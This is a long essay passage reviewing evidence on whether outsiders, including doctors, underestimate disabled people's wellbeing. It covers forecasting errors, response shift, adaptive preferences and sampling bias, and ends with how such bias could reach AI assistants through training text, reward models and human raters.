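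### What most American doctors believe

The largest of these surveys, *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021), asked 714 practising doctors across the United States whether the overall quality of life of people with significant disability was better than, the same as or worse than that of people without disability. Of these doctors, 82.4% chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The survey measured what doctors believe, not whether they are right, although people often treat it as proof that doctors misjudge disabled people's lives.

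The doctors were comparing disabled people's lives with other people's, and a doctor who thinks disabled people's lives go a little worse on average may be right. They gave no numerical rating to compare with disabled people's own, so their answers cannot show how large their error was, or whether they made one. The question also covered disability in general, and a doctor who was thinking of severe mental illness might have answered differently about deafness.

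The survey shows how common the belief is among doctors, whose judgements matter to disabled patients. Only 40.7% of the doctors were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients. Iezzoni and colleagues did not test whether doctors with a lower opinion of disabled people's lives treat them differently.

### Why outsiders predict too low

The article *Misimagining the Unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport their wellbeing to some extent and that healthy people also mispredict it. Psychologists have proposed three main reasons for the mispredictions, and Peter Ubel and his colleagues have run experiments on each.

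People imagining life with paralysis think of what it would change, such as stairs, sport and hospital appointments. They are less likely to think of supper, gossip or television, which would take up much of their week and stay roughly the same. As a result, they give the changes far too much weight when predicting their wellbeing, an error psychologists call the focusing illusion.

If the focusing illusion were the main cause, people should make higher predictions after thinking about the rest of their lives. *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2001) reports three experiments that tested this. Members of the public imagined paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and considered how it would affect many areas of life. Ten versions of the questionnaire varied which areas people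 considered and how they answered. Ratings rose significantly in only one instance, and the rise was small.

Broad areas such as work and family might be too abstract to change how people imagine a day. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson therefore tried three more concrete exercises, which Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020) describe and repeat in *Sawang-sinawang*. In the first, people rated how a disability would affect everyday events such as paying bills or sitting in traffic. In the second, they rated how it would affect the five activities that had taken most of their time the day before. In the third, they listed things that would get worse, stay the same and get better. The original experiment found no significant effect.

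Hikmiah and Rahajeng gave these exercises to Indonesian students and analysed responses from 196 of them. Students who listed changes for better and worse rated life with a permanent disability at 49.9 out of 100, compared with 39.6 for those who considered the previous day's activities. Because every student did one of the exercises, it's unclear whether listing changes raised the ratings or thinking about yesterday lowered them. Attention may still matter, but these experiments give little reason to think it explains most of the error.

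Outsiders might correctly predict the distress of the first months but fail to foresee that people adapt by finding other ways of doing things, changing what they care about and thinking about the condition less. The healthy people in the dialysis study seem to have made this mistake, since most predicted low moods even when imagining at least a year of treatment.

The patients also underestimated adaptation, although they had lived through it. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, much higher than the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. So the woman with the job offer could spend several years adapting and still misjudge how much the accident had changed her happiness.

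In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tried to correct the mistake. In an online survey, 359 people weighed saving the lives of people with paraplegia against saving the lives of healthy people. Half of them first did an exercise on how they would adapt emotionally to bad events in general and to paraplegia in particular. This group put a higher value on saving people with paraplegia than the other half did.

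The exercise made no difference in a larger experiment, in which 1,117 people valued four chronic conditions (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008, *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*). The researchers suggest that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect a condition to feel like but not how much they would give up to avoid it. If the same is true of an AI system, reminding it that people adapt might improve its forecast of the woman's mood without changing its advice.

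When outsiders predict what life with paraplegia is like, they may picture becoming paraplegic, which Reynolds and Timpe distinguish from being paraplegic. Someone could know that people adapt and still answer about the first weeks, because those are the easiest to picture. Emergency staff may be especially prone to this, since they mostly see patients in the first hours after an injury.

The 2005 experiment tested this too. Some participants considered people who already had paraplegia, and others considered people who would become paralysed. The adaptation exercise brought the values participants put on saving the lives of these two groups much closer together, to within 2% of each other. This fits the idea that outsiders dwell on the onset unless something directs them to the later years. But this is one experiment, and the value people put on saving lives may not follow their predictions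 of happiness.

Some of the error may have nothing to do with disability. Healthy people in the dialysis study underestimated their own moods, recalling an average of 0.60 for a week in which they had recorded 0.83. If they underestimate other people's moods by the same amount, this would account for about a fifth of their error in predicting dialysis patients' moods.

*It must be awful for them* found that ratings of health conditions also depend on whose perspective people take and on the context of the task. Many studies compare patients rating their own lives with healthy outsiders rating someone else's, so the two groups differ both in whether they have the condition and in whose life they judge. *What would it be like for me and for you?* (2009) criticises earlier research for this. An assistant advising a user is always judging someone else's life, so studies in which healthy people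 imagine themselves with a condition may not match its position exactly.

### Average wellbeing is lower

In a famous 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after their accident, and remembered it as 4.41 before. They may have remembered the past too fondly, but the fall is still large. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) shows that the study doesn't support the popular claim based on it, that people paralysed in an accident are as happy as before within two years. The claim may have arisen because the fall was smaller than the researchers had expected.

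Hiller searched for studies since 2000 that compared the wellbeing of disabled and non-disabled people in wealthy Western countries, and found ten. Nearly all found lower average wellbeing among disabled people. The largest covered 21 European countries and found a gap in every one, though the gap was smaller in richer countries with better social support.

A single survey can't show whether disability lowered people's wellbeing or they were already less happy. Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so they can compare each person's answers from before and after the disability began. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* notes that most research on adaptation lacks data from before the disability because it starts afterward. Such research can show that people become happier over time, but not how close they come to their earlier level of wellbeing.

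Hiller describes two well-known analyses of German and British panels. Lucas (2007) found that life satisfaction fell very little among people with mild disabilities and a good deal among those with moderate or severe ones. It stayed down for the five years the analysis covered. Even after adjusting for changes in employment and income, he found people were half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) below their earlier level. If the standard deviation were 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, the loss would be 1 point.

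Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used the same panels and found slightly more adaptation, but people with severe disabilities still had a lasting loss. Powdthavee (2009) found that people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years had an average life satisfaction of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. Hiller takes this as evidence of satisfactory lives because it is above the midpoint, though only slightly. The average is about 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, so for an average member of this group, a forecast of 3 would be more than two points too low and a forecast of 7 nearly two points too high.

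Pagán-Rodríguez found no statistically significant loss after five years. But he kept people in the sample after they stopped being disabled, and 63% of those he counted as disabled had qualified only by reporting poor health two years in a row. Many of them may have recovered from an illness, so Hiller is right to give this result less weight.

If people in Lucas's data did not adapt, failure to foresee adaptation can't fully explain outsiders' pessimism. Outsiders will also underestimate wellbeing if they overestimate the initial loss. For example, an outsider might correctly expect no recovery but predict a fall of four points when the person's wellbeing falls by only one. The near-complete adaptation in the dialysis study may also be unusual, since the study involved 49 people with one condition and little pain.

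### Is disability a mere difference?

Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view, which holds that a disability makes someone's body unusual but does not by itself make her worse off. The opposing bad-difference view holds that disability would be bad for people even in a society that fully accommodated them. Barnes can accept that disabled people are less happy on average, as long as prejudice and barriers cause the gap. Hiller argues that prejudice and barriers probably cause only part of it.

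Some of his evidence comes from studies that allow for social circumstances. In a 2020 British study, Emerson and colleagues found that social factors explained 73% of the difference in wellbeing, leaving 27% unexplained. In the study of 21 European countries, low vitality explained more of disabled people's lower emotional wellbeing than work or social contacts did. Pain and poor sleep also lower wellbeing in several conditions.

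However, the 73% and the 27% do not correspond neatly to the effects of society and the body. Hiller points out that some social losses come from the impairment; his migraines, for example, sometimes keep him from seeing people. The unexplained 27% could also include prejudice that the survey did not measure. The European study also counted people hampered in daily life by illness, so unsurprisingly many of them lacked energy.

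Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo raise the more basic objection that nobody can know how a particular disabled person's life would have gone without the disability, and that people's circumstances vary too much for any general claim about its effects to be true. Hiller replies that the same reasoning would prevent anyone from concluding that smoking causes cancer, because some smokers never get it. Large samples can reveal an average effect even when individual cases are unpredictable. This seems right, but an average effect is a weak basis for telling a particular person how her life will go.

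The best evidence for the mere-difference view comes from people who have been disabled since birth. Studies in Hiller's review found that adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy were as satisfied with their lives as other adults, perhaps because they had formed their ambitions and identities around the condition. Hiller sees some truth in the view here, but replies that most disabilities begin later, when people already have plans that the disability may disrupt. He also accepts that people would form different plans in a less prejudiced society.

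According to Hiller, Barnes has since said that *The Minority Body* would have benefited from more discussion of this research. She examines it in a later book, where she is more doubtful than Hiller that the studies agree. Hiller's evidence is strong against the claim that disabled people are on average as happy as others. It is weaker against the claim that they would be equally happy in a fully accommodating society, because no one has surveyed such a society. The first claim matters more for an assistant's forecast of the woman's next few years, because it concerns the society she lives in.

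### Differences between conditions

The size of the loss varies greatly by condition, and the direction of outsiders' error may too. The table lists some of the studies Hiller collected on particular conditions.

| Condition | Wellbeing or quality of life compared with other people |
|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | No lower in adults, but much lower in children and adolescents |
| Spina bifida | No lower in adults |
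| Spinal cord injury | Lower on average, across many studies |
| Hearing loss | Lower in older adults |
| Blindness | Substantially lower in middle-aged adults |
| Traumatic brain injury | Much lower, especially with greater impairment |
| Migraine | Much lower, and worse when chronic |

Life satisfaction also varies with severity. In a large 1990 survey that Hiller cites, 86% of people with slight disabilities were satisfied with their lives, compared with 49% of those with very severe ones. The age at which a condition begins can matter as much as the diagnosis. For example, the figure for hearing loss in older adults is a poor guide to the wellbeing of someone who was born deaf and grew up using sign language.

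Chronic pain is harder to adapt to than a loss of movement or hearing. A paralysed person can go for hours without thinking about her legs while she works or talks to a friend, but pain keeps interrupting. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of the 51 people surveyed reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. Most of those in pain had not told clinical staff, so even the people treating them could have underestimated their pain.

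Another reason depression differs is that low mood is part of the condition, so someone whose mood has fully recovered is no longer depressed in the usual sense. A forecaster who learned that people adapt to paralysis and expected the same with depression would predict too much improvement.

Outsiders may therefore be too optimistic about some conditions. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) argues that people underestimate the importance of problems that are hard to imagine and hard to adapt to. Chronic pain and depression plausibly fit that description, while paralysis is easy to imagine and people partly adapt to it. If so, an assistant that corrected every forecast upwards would give some disabled users better advice and others worse advice. It would do better to ask the woman with the job offer whether she is in pain and how she sleeps than to rely on an average for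 spinal injuries.

### Separating the real gap from the error

Outsiders who expect disabled people to be less happy than others are partly right. The Personal Wellbeing Index combines people's satisfaction with several areas of life into a score from 0 to 100. In a survey where disabled people average 54.4 and a comparison group averages 71.5, the gap is 17.1 points. If outsiders predicted 35 for the disabled group, a figure invented for this example, they would be right that the group scores lower but would expect a gap of 36.5 points.

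The outsiders expect a gap of 71.5 − 35 = 36.5 points. The gap in people's own reports is 71.5 − 54.4 = 17.1. The excess is 54.4 − 35 = 19.4, which is the prediction error without its minus sign. In general,

predicted gap = reported gap + excess.

The same sum works for the dialysis study, where all three numbers are real.

| | Worked example (0 to 100) | Riis and colleagues (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
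| Comparison group's own score | 71.5 | 0.83 |
| Disabled people's or patients' own score | 54.4 | 0.70 |
| Outsiders' prediction | 35 | −0.38 |
| Predicted gap | 36.5 | 1.21 |
| Reported gap | 17.1 | 0.13 |
| Excess | 19.4 | 1.08 |

Error makes up a little over half of the predicted gap in the worked example and almost 90% in the dialysis study. The proportion depends on the condition and the measure, so no single correction would work for every forecast.

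An assistant could also overcorrect. If its developers noticed that outsiders were too pessimistic and trained it to expect no difference, it would predict 71.5 for the disabled group. That is 17.1 points too high, nearly as large an error as the outsiders' 19.4. The assistant might then not ask a disabled user about pain, money or isolation, because it would have no reason to expect problems with them.

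If disabled people's own scores in the worked example were ten points too high, the real gap would be 27.1 points and the outsiders' error only 9.4.

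## Whether disabled people's own reports are accurate

An outsider's prediction is an error only if the disabled person's own answer is right. Her answer could be too high because she uses the rating scale differently since her injury, because she underestimates how much worse her condition has made her life, or because she has stopped wanting what she cannot have. A survey's average could also be too high because the people doing worst are less likely to answer.

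### Scale recalibration

Suppose the woman with the job offer rated her life satisfaction at 7 before her accident and rates it at 7 now. She may be as satisfied as she was before. Or she may now give a 7 to a level of satisfaction she would once have rated 5, because she compares herself with other patients instead of with her colleagues. This second possibility is called scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given number.

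Health researchers treat recalibration as one kind of response shift, which is any change in the meaning of a person's answers about her own life. She might also give different weight to parts of her life or redefine what a good life is, and these changes need not make her answers wrong. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Are They Really That Happy?* that someone who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits may really be happier, while someone who only interprets "70 out of 100" differently is not.

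Interviews have found both changes in what matters to patients and differences in how they interpret questions about their health and quality of life. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interview-based studies, including one of stem cell transplant recipients. Fifteen of those patients, just over half, had changed what they counted as a good quality of life, and some said theirs was good for their age or considering what they had been through. Sixteen said their priorities had changed, with family and friends becoming more important and work, money and a tidy house less so. In another study, men treated for prostate cancer left sexual and urinary problems out of their answers about health because they did not think of these as health problems.

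A simple model from Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, shows how much recalibration could matter. Let *h* be a person's real satisfaction, measured on the scale she used at the start. If the worst life she can imagine moves by *k*, and the distance between the worst and the best stretches or shrinks by a factor *d*, she will report

(*h* − *k*) / *d*.

Suppose the accident lowers the best life the woman can imagine from 10 to 8 and leaves the worst at 0. Then *k* is 0 and *d* is 0.8, and she reports a true wellbeing of 5.6 as a 7. An outsider's prediction of 4 would seem 3 points too low but would really be only 1.6 too low.

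Her current rating alone is not enough to determine *d* or *k*. Adaptation raises her real satisfaction, while recalibration changes only how she reports it, and either could produce the same series of answers. Prati and Senik describe the same problem in research on rising incomes and say no study there has definitively separated adaptation from recalibration.

#### How researchers test for it

In the most common method, the then-test, people re-rate an earlier period of their lives. If the woman rated the first month after her accident 3 at the time and rates it 5 today, her standards have apparently loosened by two points, assuming she remembers the month correctly.

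*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013) used a version of this test with 44 people in Dutch rehabilitation centres who had recently had a spinal cord injury. They rated their health by marking a line from death to perfect health. They also did a time trade-off, which asks how many of their remaining years they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 years and would accept 14 healthy ones instead values her present health at 14/20, or 0.7. A year stays the same length whatever happens to a person, so this measure should be harder to recalibrate.

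Some months after going home, people rated the end of their rehabilitation at 0.59 on the line, compared with the 0.67 they had given it at the time. On the time trade-off, the two values were almost identical, at 0.61 and 0.62. The researchers conclude that recalibration biased the ratings on the line.

This is evidence that people recalibrate, but the shift was in the opposite direction to the one that would support outsiders' predictions. People rated the same period lower in hindsight, so their standards had become stricter and their latest ratings probably understated how much they had improved. The time trade-off values fit this, since they rose from 0.43 early in rehabilitation to 0.69 after discharge while the ratings on the line barely changed. However, the study is small, and people's standards could already have loosened before the first interviews, about 11 weeks after the injury.

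Comparisons with life before the injury fit the sceptics' view better. Prati and Senik cite a 2012 study by Van Leeuwen and colleagues that found substantial recalibration when people with spinal cord injuries rated their lives before the accident and now. They also note that the paralysed people in Brickman's 1978 study rated their past happiness higher than a comparison group rated theirs. Fond memories could explain this, but so could a greater readiness to give high ratings.

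Lacey and colleagues used a method that doesn't rely on memory. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, from having dandruff to being paralysed from the neck down, on a scale of 0 to 100. Patients ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but all three groups gave the same average rating across the whole list. If patients simply used higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher and ranked their own disease where healthy people did. Each patient group also judged the other group's disease much as healthy people did.

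Lacey and colleagues conclude that recalibration cannot explain why patients give higher ratings. Their conclusion is convincing for ratings of a disease but less so for ratings of one's own life. People with lung disease rated a short description of their condition only slightly higher than healthy people did. Patients with a similar condition rated their own lives much higher, at 72.3, than healthy people rated the description, at 54.4. A person rating her own life may still be judging it relative to others in her situation. An earlier experiment that Lacey and colleagues describe found something similar in older adults, who apparently took "perfect health" to mean perfect health for their age.

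Another test checks whether the answers to a question keep the same relation to the answers to other questions, as they should if the question keeps its meaning. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the international spinal cord injury quality of life* applied this test to 218 people in Swiss rehabilitation after a spinal cord injury. The question about satisfaction with life as a whole kept its meaning from one month after the injury until discharge, but the question about physical health did not, because early on people answered it more negatively than their other answers would suggest.

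#### How large the effect is

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) combined 171 studies of people with various conditions. The average probability of detecting a response shift was 20%. Where the researchers could calculate the size of the shift, it averaged 0.30 standard deviations, which would be 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10 if the standard deviation were 2 points. Correcting for an inflation of that size would still leave more than two points of the 2.7-point error in the dialysis study. The average also ignores direction, so it includes shifts that made later answers too low.

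A shift of half a point can still matter to someone measuring small changes. In *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026) checked 502 results that had enough information. In 41% of them, allowing for response shift altered the conclusion about how patients' scores had changed, usually by affecting the size of the change or its statistical significance. It altered a practical decision, such as whether a treatment worked, in only 2%, but few studies had looked at decisions.

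Ubel, Loewenstein, Schwarz and Smith concluded in *Misimagining the Unimaginable* (2005) that patients make errors too. Some of these errors have little to do with illness. For instance, people report higher wellbeing on sunny days. Other errors depend on how researchers introduce a survey. People with Parkinson's disease gave different answers when Ubel's team approached them as people with Parkinson's than when it did so as members of the public.

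*A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain valued life with pain lower than people without pain did. If patients had a general habit of giving overly positive answers, people in pain should have it too. Patients' answers therefore seem to depend at least partly on what the condition is like.

### Misremembering, and giving up years for a cure

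After discharge, the people in the Dutch study valued their health at 0.69 on the time trade-off, so on average they would have given up 31% of their remaining lives for perfect health. For someone expecting to live another 40 years, that is about 12 years. The study defined perfect health as full physical, psychological and social wellbeing, which includes more than being able to walk. Even so, that is a lot to give up for people whose lives, on most reports, go fairly well.

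Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, used the same measure to survey 567 members of the public and 195 patients who had been given a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Of the patients, 100 had since had the operation reversed. These former patients put a much lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did, and their answers were close to the public's.

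The former patients had lived with a colostomy but valued the condition as outsiders do, which counts against the view that experience corrects the outsiders' mistake. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients applied a theory about how colostomies affect people's lives instead of remembering how they had felt. If so, this also casts doubt on the then-test, which relies on the same kind of memory.

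Another explanation is that people judge a condition relative to their current situation. *It must be awful for them* applies prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses from a starting point, to differences of this kind. For a current patient, the starting point is life with a colostomy, while a former patient would be losing normal bowel function again. They could disagree without either misremembering. It is also possible that the patients who most disliked the colostomy were the keenest to have it reversed.

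How to interpret the trade-offs depends on what wellbeing is. If it is mood, people who feel nearly as good as healthy people should give up very little of their remaining life for a cure. In the dialysis study, average mood was 0.70 for patients and 0.83 for healthy people, where 0 is neutral. If a year is worth its average mood, a patient whose mood would rise to 0.83 after a cure breaks even by giving up 1 − 0.70/0.83, or 16%, of her remaining years. But the patients believed their mood would have averaged 1.16 without kidney disease. By that estimate, the break-even point is 1 − 0.70/1.16, or 40%.

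Patients can be willing to give up years of life to be rid of a condition because they make the same mistake as outsiders and overestimate how much it affects mood. Under hedonism, such a patient's reports of her mood remain credible, and she would lose more wellbeing than she gained from the trade. Former colostomy patients' low valuations would likewise be weak evidence of how they felt at the time.

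If wellbeing is satisfied desire, the trade-off is better evidence of it than the mood reports. A person who would give up 12 years to be cured has a strong unmet desire, even if she is cheerful on an ordinary day. Her mood reports would be accurate but would leave out part of her loss, and outsiders who expected her to have low wellbeing could be closer to the truth than the dialysis figures suggest.

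The answer is less clear on the full-information version of the theory. If the woman with the job offer wants to walk again because she expects to be much happier, her desire might weaken if she learned that she probably would not be. But the information would make no difference if she wants to walk because she loved hill-walking. The colostomy study asked people how much they would trade but not why, so it cannot distinguish these two kinds of desire.

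### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, a preference is adaptive when a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he does not regard as suspect in the same way.

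Amartya Sen worried that deprived people come to want less, and Gabriel applies this worry to AI. The worry is also about measurement, because a survey of happiness or desires can make severe deprivation look mild if people have learned to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum responds in *Women and Human Development* (2000) by judging people's lives against her list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. On her approach, lacking these things does not become acceptable because a person is content without them.

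Applied to disability, the adaptive preference argument is that disabled people report good lives because they have given up on what they cannot have. Elizabeth Barnes replies in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this begs the question. Everyone's preferences adjust to circumstances. A man too short for professional basketball takes up something else, and nobody discounts his happiness. Critics who discount disabled people's testimony must therefore show that these people have adjusted to something bad. But whether disability is bad for people is the point in dispute, and the testimony is part of the evidence, so critics cannot dismiss it by assuming that disability is bad.

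Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Men there earned more for lighter work, and only men could be promoted. Jayamma did not protest because she saw this as the way things were. Her acceptance fits Elster's account because equal pay had never been available to her, and it fits Sen's and Nussbaum's because she lacked money and opportunities she could have used.

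Barnes's objection does not justify the kiln's pay system, because anyone can establish that Jayamma was underpaid by comparing her wages and work with the men's, without deciding how much weight to give her contentment. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had not complained about their conditions but began to protest after a government programme gave them information and a chance to organise. This change is good evidence that their earlier acceptance depended on having no alternative.

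Elster's account doesn't clearly apply to Anita, the contented deaf woman in Marsh's example. If she has been deaf since birth, she did not first enjoy hearing and then talk herself out of wanting it. Nussbaum's early list, which required the use of all five senses, would count Anita as deprived, and the later version would not, even though her life is the same in both cases. This is the circularity that Barnes objects to, because the judgement that Anita is deprived comes entirely from a prior decision that hearing is necessary.

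A critic could look for independent evidence, as with Jayamma's wages. If Anita's school had refused to teach her sign language and she had grown up with hardly anyone to talk to, her contentment would deserve some suspicion, because isolation is bad for hearing people too. But *Disability and the Goods of Life* found that sensory disabilities are compatible with close relationships, so a critic can't assume that she is isolated. The critic might also argue directly that hearing is valuable, for instance because it makes music possible. That may be a good argument, but calling Anita's preference adaptive adds nothing to it.

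Barnes's reply therefore succeeds against a blanket dismissal of disabled people's reports, but particular reports can still be doubted. Even those reports may be accurate. Jayamma could have been as satisfied as she said. Sen and Nussbaum deny that her satisfaction shows her life was going well, which is a claim about what wellbeing is.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Surveys miss people who have died, which matters most for fatal conditions. *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (ALS) gradually paralyses people and on average kills them within three years of the first symptoms. Studies disagree about whether quality of life falls as the paralysis advances. *Ethical Principles in Patient-Centered Medical Care to Support Quality of Life* attributes this partly to sampling, since some studies recruit people soon after diagnosis and others recruit long-term survivors. Studies of people living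 on ventilators also miss those who refused one because they expected to be miserable on it.

In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues emailed the carers of 103 locked-in ALS patients in Poland and interviewed 19 of the patients. Eleven rated their quality of life above zero on a scale from −5 to 5, and eight rated it below. All 17 who were on invasive ventilation said they would choose it again. Polish law did not let them stop ventilation once it had begun, so unhappy patients who might have ended treatment elsewhere were still alive to take part. But nobody knows how the other 84 patients would have answered.

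Researchers also leave people out deliberately. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout excluded people with severe emotional problems from their study of spinal cord injury, and two participants later withdrew because of major pain. Both groups probably had below-average wellbeing.

The more people who don't answer a survey, the more their answers could have changed its average. Suppose 60% of those approached answer and average 6.5, while outsiders predict 4. If the other 40% would have averaged 4.5, the true average is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 5.7, and the outsiders' error shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. The error would disappear only if the other 40% averaged 0.25, which would mean almost all of them answering 0. But if only 18% had answered, as in the Polish study, the error would disappear if the rest averaged about 3.5.

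#### When a carer answers instead

Some people cannot report their own quality of life. *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life* covers 351 care-home residents with dementia, of whom 226 could rate their own. For the others, researchers had only the ratings of staff and relatives. Among residents who could answer, staff ratings averaged 7.8 points lower than the residents' own, and relatives' ratings averaged 7.2 points lower. Residents rated their quality of life lower if they were in pain, had fallen or were physically restrained, which suggests that they were responding to what was happening to them. Carers gave lower ratings when they were distressed themselves.

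A larger European study, *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, found a smaller difference in the same direction. The 1,330 people with dementia in the study rated their own quality of life at an average of 33.2 points, and their carers rated it at 29.8.

Some of the gap between carers' and patients' ratings comes from how carers interpret the question. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, combined 96 dementia studies. When carers gave their own opinion, their ratings were 0.53 standard deviations below the patients'. When researchers asked them to answer as the patient would, the difference was 0.25. So carers may know that the patient is fairly content and still think the patient's life is going badly. However, the comparison is mostly between different studies, and on one questionnaire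 carers gave higher ratings than patients.

Engel and colleagues also cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with how they used to be. Neither comparison is obviously right. The difference between patients' and carers' ratings tends to grow as dementia becomes more severe. This could mean that patients lose insight into their condition, or that carers find it harder to tell how patients feel.

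Carers of locked-in patients show a less consistent pattern. In the Polish study, they overestimated how depressed the patients were. They also rated the patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, but that difference could have been due to chance. *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 locked-in patients with their partners and found no reliable difference between their average ratings. But on one measure, eight partners rated the patient's quality of life too low and six rated it too high. The patients whose partners rated it too low tended to be more contented.

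Leaving out people with severe dementia probably makes the average too high. Filling in their missing answers with carers' ratings probably makes it too low, because carers know the patient well but are still outsiders. Reporting both figures would at least give a range.

### Which doubts could close the gap

Recalibration could explain part of the gap between outsiders' predictions and disabled people's reports. In the worked example at the end of the previous section, outsiders' predictions were 19.4 points too low on a scale from 0 to 100. If recalibration inflated the reports by 0.30 standard deviations, and the standard deviation were 20 points, the error would shrink by 6 points to 13.4. To remove the error, recalibration would have to inflate the reports by about three times as much.

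In studies where few people respond, such as those of locked-in syndrome, the missing responses could explain the whole gap between the wellbeing disabled people report and what outsiders predict. That is unlikely in the dialysis study, because patients who declined to take part reported moods similar to those of participants.

Misremembering hardly affects the dialysis result, because patients reported how they felt at the time. It is a bigger problem for studies that ask people to look back, and for anyone who relies on former patients. Patients' willingness to give up years of life doesn't cast doubt on their mood reports. But if wellbeing consists in getting what you want, outsiders may have been less wrong about patients' wellbeing than about their mood.

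Showing that disabled people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances does not make outsiders' predictions of how they feel or rate their lives any more accurate. Healthy people's predictions about mood on dialysis were wrong even if the patients ought to want more from life. An objective list theorist can still say that the patients' lives are going worse than their moods suggest, but would need to name what the patients lack.

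## How the error could enter a trained model

Outsiders' low expectations could reach an assistant through the text it learned from, the people who rated its replies, a model that judged those replies by written rules, or what the assistant infers when a user mentions a diagnosis. The text comes first in training and affects the other three.

### Text about disability

A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. To do this well, it has to learn what writers usually say about a subject, whether or not they are right. If passages about spinal injury usually go on to describe grief and dependence, the model learns to expect them. It can draw on the same associations when a user tells it about her injury.

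Any one disability affects few people, so outsiders probably wrote most of the text about it. Writing about disability also tends to focus on loss and need. Newspapers report accidents, lawyers list everything their clients have lost, and charities appeal for money, but hardly anyone describes an ordinary day years later. A model trained on this text could underestimate wellbeing in later years, even if the text is accurate about the first months.

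Evidence about the training text itself is limited. Wu and Ebling (2024), in *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, cite a 2020 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, who found that comments mentioning mental illness in training data tended to involve negative topics. Negative associations need not be mistaken, though, and low expectations of wellbeing may be closer to the truth for mental illness than for paralysis.

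A model keeps some of what it learned from text through later training. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it starts with that model's associations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices.

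The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That many comparisons did not close the gap for reward models built on a third family, Qwen. Other researchers had trained another pair using a method that preserves more of the original model, and a large gap remained in that pair after more than 630,000 comparisons.

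Christian and colleagues did not test beliefs about disability. But the woman's job offer involves a trade-off between achievement and friendship, so a difference of this kind could affect the advice she gets. Very few of the comparisons in a typical collection are likely to be about working life after a spinal injury. When raters have provided little guidance on a subject, a reward model probably relies more on what it learned from text.

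### Raters who share a mistaken belief

In the standard model of preference learning, each reply has a reward *r*, a number for how good it is. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = *s*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where *s* is the logistic function, *s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). This is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. Developers use it in reverse: they have the raters' choices, and they look for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

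Let A be the reply that urges the woman to give herself time, and B the one that asks about the work and the office. In this invented example, people who live with paralysis favour B by 1.0, so they choose A with probability *s*(−1.0), or 27%. Outsiders judge the replies the same way, except that they expect full-time work to be too much for her, which adds 1.5 to A. They therefore favour A by 0.5 and choose it 62% of the time.

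If every rater is an outsider, the reward model learns that A leads by 0.5, which is the sum of the raters' judgement of the replies (−1.0) and their bias (+1.5). The choices don't show that the 1.5 comes from a belief about paralysis.

Now suppose that 90% of the raters are outsiders and 10% live with the condition. The pool chooses A with a probability of

0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.587,

or 59%. The reward difference that fits this share is ln(0.587 / 0.413), so A leads by about 0.35. The people with first-hand knowledge have reduced its lead but not reversed it. The sign turns when outsiders make up about 65% of the raters: with fewer outsiders than that, the reward model favours B, and with more it favours A.

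The result also depends on the size of the bias, as the table shows for a pool with 90% outsiders.

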